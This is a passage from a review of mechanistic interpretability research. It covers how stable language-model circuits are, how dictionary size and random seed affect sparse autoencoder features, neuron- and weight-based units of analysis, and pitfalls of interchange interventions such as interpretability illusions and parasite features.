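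The scores differ so much because the strict core contains few edges but connects many components. Across the models, it included 48% to 91% of the components in the five circuits combined. Keeping all of those components' outgoing edges restores much of the original network, including connections that the search had rejected.

A high node-level score can support the claim that a set of heads and MLPs is enough for copying, but it can't establish the finer-grained claim that the listed connections are enough. Here the coarser explanation is also more stable, because the searches agreed much better about the components than about the connections. But it is less informative about how the components work together.

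### What the copying experiments leave open

The smallest advantage the researchers could reliably detect on a circuit's own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points when they gave the excluded edges values from other prompts, but these disappeared when they zeroed the edges instead. They take this to mean that the small advantage was an artifact. But zeroing also left the circuits in the larger models almost unable to copy, so there was little room for an advantage to appear.

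Another test swapped the model's complete state at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in three of the five models the swap worked best at the last layer, where the state already contains the answer. A swap there would succeed even if the model had processed rare and common words differently in earlier layers.

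The search also made a single decision about each edge for all word positions, so it could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. And it treated each head or MLP as a unit, so it couldn't detect specialization among the features inside one. In a smaller experiment on choosing between "is" and "are", edges specific to one band again helped the others almost as much, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to copying.

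Stability clearly favors the shared core over any one band's circuit, because the core works across bands and the searches find it more reliably. Proportionality also favors the core, because edges found in a single band make almost no difference once we include the edges found in most conditions. But they make a difference of up to 76 points if we include only the strict core. Whether an edge matters can therefore depend on which other edges are included, as we would expect if the connections are redundant.

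Specificity doesn't help us choose between the circuits, because cutting edges can only preserve or damage the model's ability to copy. To control which word it copies, we have to change the activations that travel along the edges. A representation of the word to copy would therefore be more specific than any list of edges.

### Do different circuits do the same thing?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would document the same thing. Mahale searched for indirect object identification circuits in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices, with every option taken from published work. The choices included the search objective, the ablation values, and the rule for deciding how many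 edges to keep.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common one attributed the behavior to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Using the same evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any of the other six choices, but the statements still differed in 59% of pairs.

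*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests an obvious reply, which is that the circuits look different but do the same thing. Mahale rejects this because the circuits made their mistakes on different examples. The evidence is a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015.

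This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of examples, including the few where both are wrong, but we would expect that much agreement by chance, so kappa is 0. If the two circuits were each right 51% of the time, again with unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about half of the examples and kappa would still be 0. We therefore can't tell from kappa whether both circuits do the task well or barely do it.

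Mahale's circuits include both kinds. A third of them had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 edges. Average accuracy varied with circuit size, from 51%, hardly better than guessing between two names, to 95%. Agreement rose with accuracy, from 52% to 92%, but kappa stayed below 0.05.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (models above 70M) | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Words in the prompts | Choices in the analysis |
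| Average overlap between circuits | 37% to 59% | 14% (median 4%) |
| Accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's | 51% to 95%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93% | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

The last row shows that the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kappa was also near zero for pairs of Pythia circuits from the same band. If a low kappa meant different mechanisms, circuits from the same band would differ more than circuits from different bands, which is hard to believe.

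Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which circuits each study kept and what it meant by "interchangeable". The Pythia study used one search method, with settings chosen so that the circuits would work, and then tested whether a circuit from one band could do the task in another. Mahale kept circuits that hardly worked and tested whether they failed on the same examples. The models and tasks also differed, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between them. Nobody has run the Pythia study's transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits.

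Chen and colleagues showed that circuits with little overlap can still agree. Using the same model and task as Mahale, they searched for one circuit and then for another that shared as few edges with it as possible. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Their overlap of 4.1% was about the same as the median in Mahale's study, but they agreed on every example because both always chose the right name.

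The second circuit works when everything else is switched off, but we don't know whether it would do the job in the full model if the first one failed. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with the second one. The search also favored circuits whose removal would break the task.

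Mahale's finding about the written statements holds despite the problem with kappa. Among circuits of equal size, the statements still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random sets of edges. The searches were picking up something real about the model, but not consistently enough for one analyst to rely on another's description. All the disagreements came from circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the statement that the behavior is spread across much of the network, which doesn't explain much.

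At most part of the 73% is a failure of stability in Woodward's sense. The values that replace the excluded components are background conditions inside the model, but the search objective and the number of edges to keep are not. Changing those settings gives us a different circuit to test and doesn't show that the earlier one stopped working.

Proportionality and stability can both rule out many of Mahale's circuits. A ten-edge circuit that barely beats guessing, for example, leaves out too much of what makes a difference. These two criteria are much less useful for choosing between Chen and colleagues' two circuits, which are similar in size and equally accurate. Stability might be a reason to prefer one if only that one kept working with other replacement values or on other kinds of sentence. Specificity might be a reason if patching different names into one circuit gave finer control over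 the answer than patching them into the other.

Specifying the behavior to be explained in more detail could also narrow the choice of circuits. With another search method, Chen and colleagues required the circuits only to give the right name, and the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges. When they required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible token, the two least similar shared 34%. Many sets of edges can produce the right name, but fewer can also reproduce the model's other predictions.

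## How finely to divide a model's features

To control which word a model copies, researchers need a finer unit than an attention head or an MLP, such as the pattern of activity that represents the word. They usually look for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, and they must choose how many patterns it can contain before training it.

### Rewriting activations as a sparse sum

Let x be the list of numbers that a layer passes on for one token. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

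x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The directions d₁ to dₘ, one for each feature, are the same for every input, and so is the offset b. The strengths f₁ to fₘ depend on x. They can't be negative, and for any one token nearly all of them are zero. The autoencoder learns its directions, and the rule for computing strengths, by minimizing a loss function such as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

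The first term penalizes errors in the approximation, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Raising λ leaves fewer features active and makes the errors larger. A newer version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths. Both versions assume that features are directions, the same assumption behind linear alignment maps.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size, m. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The average number of active features per token stayed between 35 and 44, even though the largest dictionary had 128 times as many features as the smallest. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* compares the number of features to a knob that sets the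 resolution at which we see the model.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues give an early example involving base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, which responded to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encoded readable text.

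Some splits result from the penalty on active features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every colored shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, each description needs only one. The penalty therefore favors the combined features, such as "blue square", even if the network handles color and shape separately.

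Whether "blue square" is too fine depends on the behavior. If all nine combinations of color and shape are equally likely and the model only has to name the color, "which color" has a proportionality of 1 and "which combination" has 0.5. If the model has to name both color and shape, the scores are reversed.

Absorption produces features with misleading labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a dictionary with one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" feature can take over encoding the first letter, so the general feature stays off for "lion" and on for other L-words. Ablating the general feature to test whether a model uses first letters would miss every such exception. In Woodward's terms, the label conveys inaccurate information about when the effect would occur.

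### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides up what a smaller one already contains. They did this by moving features from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature in the larger dictionary as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7.

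Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the 768-feature dictionary. One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all the new features to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two dictionaries. Adding the other features usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Using them to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary almost always left fewer features active. It also lowered the error on average, though individual swaps often raised it.

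So small dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse. But deciding whether a feature is new or a finer version of an old one is partly a matter of judgment, because Leask and colleagues chose the cutoff by looking at the data and used 0.4 for another model, Gemma 2.

They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in one of the large dictionaries, to see whether the features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

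This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and decomposing the dictionary doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" out of "German" and "electricity". Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

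### The same data with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose held the size constant and changed only the random seed from which training starts. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the directions the features write and once for the directions the autoencoders use to detect them. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

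Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

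When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a close match. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions and let several features share a match. They also used smaller dictionaries and trained them with a sparsity penalty, a method Paulo and Belrose found to depend less on the seed than TopK. More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that additional data helps less and less, and that dictionaries can work well even when their features aren't reproducible.

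The seed is part of the researcher's tool, like the settings of a circuit search, so seed dependence isn't instability in Woodward's sense. A direction that only one run finds may still affect the model's output in the same way on every prompt. To test its stability, we would have to steer with it on new prompts or after further training. The seed experiments do show that the same procedure could have produced several different dictionaries, so finding a feature in one of them is poor evidence that there is no better way to divide the model's features.

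### Keeping several grains at once

Nested dictionaries are an attempt to avoid choosing one size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), named after the Russian dolls, trains dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. Suppose the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 features have to approximate the activations by themselves, then the first 4,000, then all of them. The main part of the loss adds up the errors:

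loss = ‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₀₀₀‖².

This discourages absorption. If the first 1,000 features include "starts with L" but not "lion", the smallest dictionary has no "lion" feature, so its "starts with L" feature has to be active for that word too.

Nesting also seems to help with specificity. Leask and colleagues describe a test in which researchers ablate the features most relevant to one category of text, then check whether a classifier for that category fails while classifiers for other categories still work. Ordinary dictionaries tended to score lower as they grew, though not steadily. Finer features therefore didn't give more precise control, perhaps because each one covered too little of the category. By contrast, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested dictionaries score at or near the top on similar tests and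 stay as good or improve as they grow. It also warns that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

A nested dictionary gives a coarse and a fine description of the same layer. The researcher still chooses the dictionary sizes, and the loss trains the features to reconstruct activations at each size. Explaining a particular answer from the model still requires finding out which description the answer depends on.

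### Neurons as the unit

We could avoid dictionaries by using the units the model already has. Cammarata's 2026 essay defends this approach, partly by reexamining InceptionV1, the image model that helped persuade researchers that neurons were too tangled to study. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with modern improvements to its architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

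Neurons therefore split too, but the size of the network sets the grain, not the size of a dictionary that someone trained afterward.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend partly on how many of a neuron's weak activations we count. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

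How finely to divide features also depends on whether we look at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if we judge it by its inputs, but only one if we judge it by its output. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

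Critics of the essay wanted stronger evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Later studies have supplied some of the missing measurements. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in words, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the model only had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, which is easy if the description names the right topic. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This matters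 for proportionality because it shows that a short description keeps most, but not all, of what makes a difference to the model's output.

In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, though neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record here. Potts points out in *Methodological disaster zone* that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and detecting concepts.

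A single neuron or dictionary feature writes along one fixed direction, so turning up a "John" neuron can make the model favor "John" but not "Mary". Choosing among many outputs requires a set. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Yavuz's experiments on subsets suggest that such a set may be one of several that work.

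Studying neurons doesn't require a second training run, so it avoids the dependence on random seeds that Paulo and Belrose reported. Neurons may also be fairly stable when the model changes, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had.

It is less certain that the descriptions hold across different kinds of data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions would be most useful in these cases, and we can't infer much about such cases from good results on ordinary text.

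### Pieces of the weights

Neurons and dictionary features both describe activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides up the weights instead. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which measures how strongly one pattern is present in its input and outputs another pattern in proportion.

On any input, the model should need only a few of the pieces. A second network estimates which ones, and the training procedure then removes the others, partly or completely, in many combinations. Some combinations are adversarial, found by searching for those that do the most damage. If the output is preserved, the removed pieces were unnecessary for that input.

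This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance. Once we fix the pieces that matter, no change to the rest should affect the output. An ordinary autoencoder isn't trained to meet this requirement, because its loss depends only on how well it reproduces the activations, whether or not later layers use them.

The requirement also discourages splitting. Suppose the method split one piece into many narrow copies, each for a different context, and marked only one as necessary at a time. Switching several "unnecessary" copies back on would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

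Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They ran the method with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available pieces, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. In transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate whole MLPs, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

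The constant count across the four runs is the best evidence so far that a method can find a grain without the researcher setting it. But the runs may not have found the same pieces, just as two dictionaries of equal size can have different features. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights can be decomposed in more than one way unless something else constrains the decomposition. They tie each piece to the activation features that it reads or writes, and have applied this method to the much larger Qwen3-8B. But if those features depend on the random seed, the pieces may too.

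The irrelevance is also only approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an estimated importance above 0.1, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.95, about the original model's loss 11% of the way through training. A 20-step adversarial search changed the output moderately, and a 160-step search destroyed it. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't desirable.

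Pieces of weights have an advantage for control because people can edit them permanently. Bushnaq and colleagues edited them by hand to change how their model predicts emotions, and they present this as a proof of concept.

### Description length

In Leask and colleagues' experiments, every increase in dictionary size reduced reconstruction error, so we can't choose a size by reconstruction error alone. A common alternative is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activations. The description's length is the number of bits needed to list the directions, specify which features are active and how strongly, and correct the remaining error.

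We can use Leask and colleagues' figures to roughly compare description lengths for dictionaries of 49,152 and 98,304 features. Naming one feature takes 15.6 bits in the smaller dictionary and 16.6 in the larger. With averages of 42.4 and 43.9 active features per token, naming them all takes about 661 bits per token in the smaller dictionary and 728 in the larger. The larger one has 6% less squared error. If we treat the error as random noise spread evenly over the layer's 768 numbers, this saves (768/2) × log₂(1.21/1.14), or about 33 bits per token. That is less than the 67 extra bits needed for the names, so the last doubling makes the description longer, even before we count the 49,152 directions it adds.

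Description length also corrects the bias toward combined features such as "blue square". Naming one of three colors and one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of their nine combinations. But a dictionary of separate colors and shapes needs only six directions, while a dictionary of combinations needs nine. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, the dictionaries would need 200 and 10,000 directions.

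Description length and proportionality both penalize unnecessary detail, but they differ in what counts as unnecessary. Suppose a layer's activations encode which language a prompt is in, and the answer is the same in every language. A short description of the activations has to include the language, because we couldn't reconstruct them without it, but a proportional cause of the answer leaves it out. Description length is therefore a fourth criterion, at least when we are describing the activations.

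Proportionality and description length agree more closely if we describe the output instead. Bushnaq and colleagues count only the pieces needed for the output, and prefer fewer of them by Occam's razor, as long as the pieces are about equally complex. But proportionality depends only on how a variable groups the states of the cause, not on how hard that grouping is to state. W, the variable for any state of a layer that leads to "Scar", is perfectly proportional, but a direct list of its states could be enormous, which would count heavily against it under description length.

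But the same grouping can also be described very briefly as "any state from which the later layers produce 'Scar'". This description is short because it refers to the rest of the network without explaining how that part works, so description length can exclude W only if we first decide what a description may mention. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that interpretability requires minimum description length, but they also ask what kind of description to use.

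## Testing high-level algorithms in language models

Features and pieces of weights describe what a model represents. To explain how the model gets from a question to an answer, we also need to describe how it combines them. Researchers propose an algorithm for this and test it with interchange interventions, which swap internal activations between runs on different inputs. In trained language models, the algorithm often predicts the effects of some swaps correctly and others incorrectly.

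### When an algorithm fits only in part

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The model always gave the right sum, but it could have added the numbers in several ways. They tested seven hypotheses about what each layer contains: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Suppose a layer contains X + Y, the base input is 4 + 2 + 8, and the source input is 3 + 9 + 7. Copying X + Y from the source input replaces 6 with 12, so the answer should change from 14 to 20.

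Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be found. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the complete sum fitted only partly. X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

A score of, say, 70% is hard to interpret. The algorithm might describe most inputs correctly, or it might be the wrong algorithm and still predict many swaps. Earlier researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded, but a single failure disqualified a set. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different inputs to different algorithms. They assign any remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum. This algorithm always fits because it is the near-empty explanation that the model computes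 the answer and then outputs it.

They score the result in two ways. Faithfulness is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. Strength is the share of inputs that don't need the trivial algorithm:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs).

For the addition task, they tried swaps in both directions between all 1,000 inputs and set a minimum faithfulness. A search then assigned each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping its faithfulness at or above the minimum.

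At layer 7, single algorithms and combinations covered about the same share of inputs when the minimum faithfulness was 80%, but combinations covered more when it was 90% to 100%. The second task, judging whether logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)" are true, gave a similar result. At layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the 64 inputs with perfect faithfulness, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% faithfulness, every algorithm covered every input, alone or combined with others.

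That last result is less impressive than it sounds. In the test of whether layer 10 still stores X, the source's X differs from the base's half the time, and that difference changes the answer only half the time. The correct answer therefore changes in about a quarter of swaps, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 75%. The 80% threshold is barely above this, which may be why so many different algorithms reached it.

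Strength also counts inputs without measuring how much an algorithm explains. "The layer stores X" means only that the model hasn't finished using X, but it counts as much as "the layer stores X + Y".

The trade-off resembles the one Blanchard and colleagues described between breadth and guidance. We can apply an algorithm to more inputs and accept some failures, or restrict it to the inputs where it works. If we restrict it, we need a rule for which inputs qualify, because a list gives no guidance about inputs that aren't on it.

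### Using the failures to improve the algorithm

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such a rule and then use it to revise the algorithm. Their main example is also a fine-tuned GPT-2 small. The model sees six symbols and has to work out whether a statement about them is true:

answer = (A and B) or C.

A is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth match. Each is true half the time. The model learned only from correct answers, so it could have learned the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" instead.

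The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly. Here it was right 99.7% of the time.
2. Find a place in the network that seems to hold the proposed variable. Li and colleagues deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the answer. It fitted almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, but also scored about 78% at an earlier token in layer 7.
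3. Sort the inputs into groups, or buckets. Two inputs are linked if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and a bucket is a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In the first bucket, "A and B" was false. In the remaining inputs, it was true.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs in. One classifier used the truth values of A, B and C, and another used features from a sparse autoencoder. Both worked, and they largely agreed.

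The buckets suggest that the location in layer 7 holds C rather than the answer. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so copying either one has the same effect.

If the location held C perfectly, a swap would fail only when C is false in the source and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. The chance of that is 1/2 × 3/8, or 3/16, so the expected score is 81%. The observed score of 78% is close, so most of the failures probably came from testing the wrong variable rather than from noise in the network.

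Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a separate variable and repeated the process. This variable fitted almost perfectly at a later token in layer 7 and partly at a token in layer 5, where the buckets differed in whether A was true. Two rounds were enough to get from "the answer" to the full formula. They conclude that the model doesn't use the equivalent formula, but they don't report searching for its intermediate steps, "A or C" and "B or C".

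The method also worked on a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompts listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, but the hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. When a classifier selected inputs by position, 90% of swaps among them succeeded, and when it used sparse autoencoder features instead, 98% did. The restricted claim is still useful because the swaps work even though position varies among the selected inputs.

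Another experiment shows that high accuracy within a bucket can be misleading. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for directions that encode the language spoken in a city, and only 14.3% of swaps succeeded. The method then found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so an intervention with no effect would pass. Because the proposed variable never changes within the bucket, its specificity there is undefined (zero divided by zero). Li and colleagues don't treat these scores as a success, and they conclude that the directions fail to represent language in general.

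A bucket should therefore count as evidence for an algorithm only if the correct result of a swap varies within that bucket. Researchers also still have to supply the task and the first hypothesis. Most of the hypotheses Li and colleagues tested had a single variable.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A low score is at least a warning that something is wrong. A high score can also mislead, even with linear maps.

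Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose a layer has two directions. The first distinguishes the two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second can change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs. The source input's activation is (1, 0) and the base input's is (−1, 0). Patching the first direction alone has no effect on the output, and patching the second alone just replaces 0 with 0.

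Now patch along the diagonal between them. The source and base differ by 2 along the first direction, and half of that difference lies along the diagonal in each coordinate, so the patch adds (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both original runs. The output changes as if the patch had copied a variable the model uses, but the patch has activated a dormant pathway instead. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

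In indirect object identification, a direction inside one MLP layer seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP layers have plenty of directions that have no effect on later layers, because many patterns of neuron activity cancel out when the layer adds its output to the residual stream.

One could reply that the layer does carry the order of the names, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same reasoning would apply to almost every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. They didn't reject the method altogether, and they also found a direction for the order of the names in the residual stream that further experiments supported.

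In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. A real representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that includes such a direction isn't necessarily wrong.

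### Parasite features

In 2026, Sutter and colleagues described a broader problem that doesn't depend on ignored directions. Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They then add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and that has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one.

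A linear map can still combine the new neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If we copy the combined variable from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", the model continues with "are". The model therefore passes the usual test for implementing an algorithm in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, although gender has no such effect. Sutter and colleagues call the combined variable a parasite feature.

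The algebra is simple. A linear map can read a difference along one direction, r, and write it along another, w:

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] × w.

If r measures gender and w points partly along the number direction, the map turns a difference in gender into a change in number. Suppose the values of r for masculine and feminine subjects differ by 2, and changing the verb requires a shift of 6 along the number direction. Then w needs a component of 3 in that direction, because 2 × 3 = 6. A rotation can't amplify the difference this way because it has to read and write along the same direction.

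Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear parasite exists under three conditions. One direction has to separate the inputs into two groups, and another has to control the output. The groups also have to be compact enough, and far enough apart, that swaps within a group don't change the output but swaps between groups do. They prove a similar result for rotations, which requires a wider separation.

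Here, both directions can be in regular use, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, where one direction does nothing and the other is normally inactive. A real model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she" and number to choose between "is" and "are", so the mistake lies in connecting the two directions.

Each map in the experiments was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In the agreement experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs, although every subject was singular. This worked on held-out sentences in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did as well as the more flexible map (about 13 compared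 with about 12), so allowing only rotations doesn't guarantee protection against results like this.

The addition experiment matters more than the test of whether gender controls verb number, because its hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and an interpretability benchmark had suggested that the model might use a variable for carrying the one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model uses such a variable, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81.

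Rotations couldn't find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps of the same kind to use the carry to change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of the correct 10. Each worked at least 96.6% of the time. The model surely doesn't have nine mechanisms that add the wrong amount when there is a carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that it has a mechanism that adds 10.

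They also removed the two directions that the map for 10 had found. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. Other parts of the model could have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use those directions for carrying. The result also doesn't rule out every kind of carry variable, since the model might, for example, store one non-linearly.

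### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

If a located variable is part of how a model solves a task, it should help us predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They located variables using familiar prompts, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the algorithm, such as replacing dollars with lira or translating people's names.

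Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from a new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the results match the algorithm's predictions, they take this as a sign that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. They compared the method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognize correct answers from activations chosen without causal tests.

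The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of 10 tests on changed prompts and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On indirect object identification with translated names, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence. When the task was to judge whether a price fell within a range, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar prompts. After the currency was changed, the probe scored 0.627, compared with 0.856 for counterfactual simulation.

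The advantage was smaller when researchers knew less about the algorithm. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where they knew little beyond the shared format, the method scored 0.81 after they added distracting text, compared with 0.77 for confidence.

This is good evidence that interventions can locate something useful, which can stay useful when the wording changes. But a high swap score didn't guarantee good predictions. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it gets the answer right. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictive success to choose between locations with similar swap scores.

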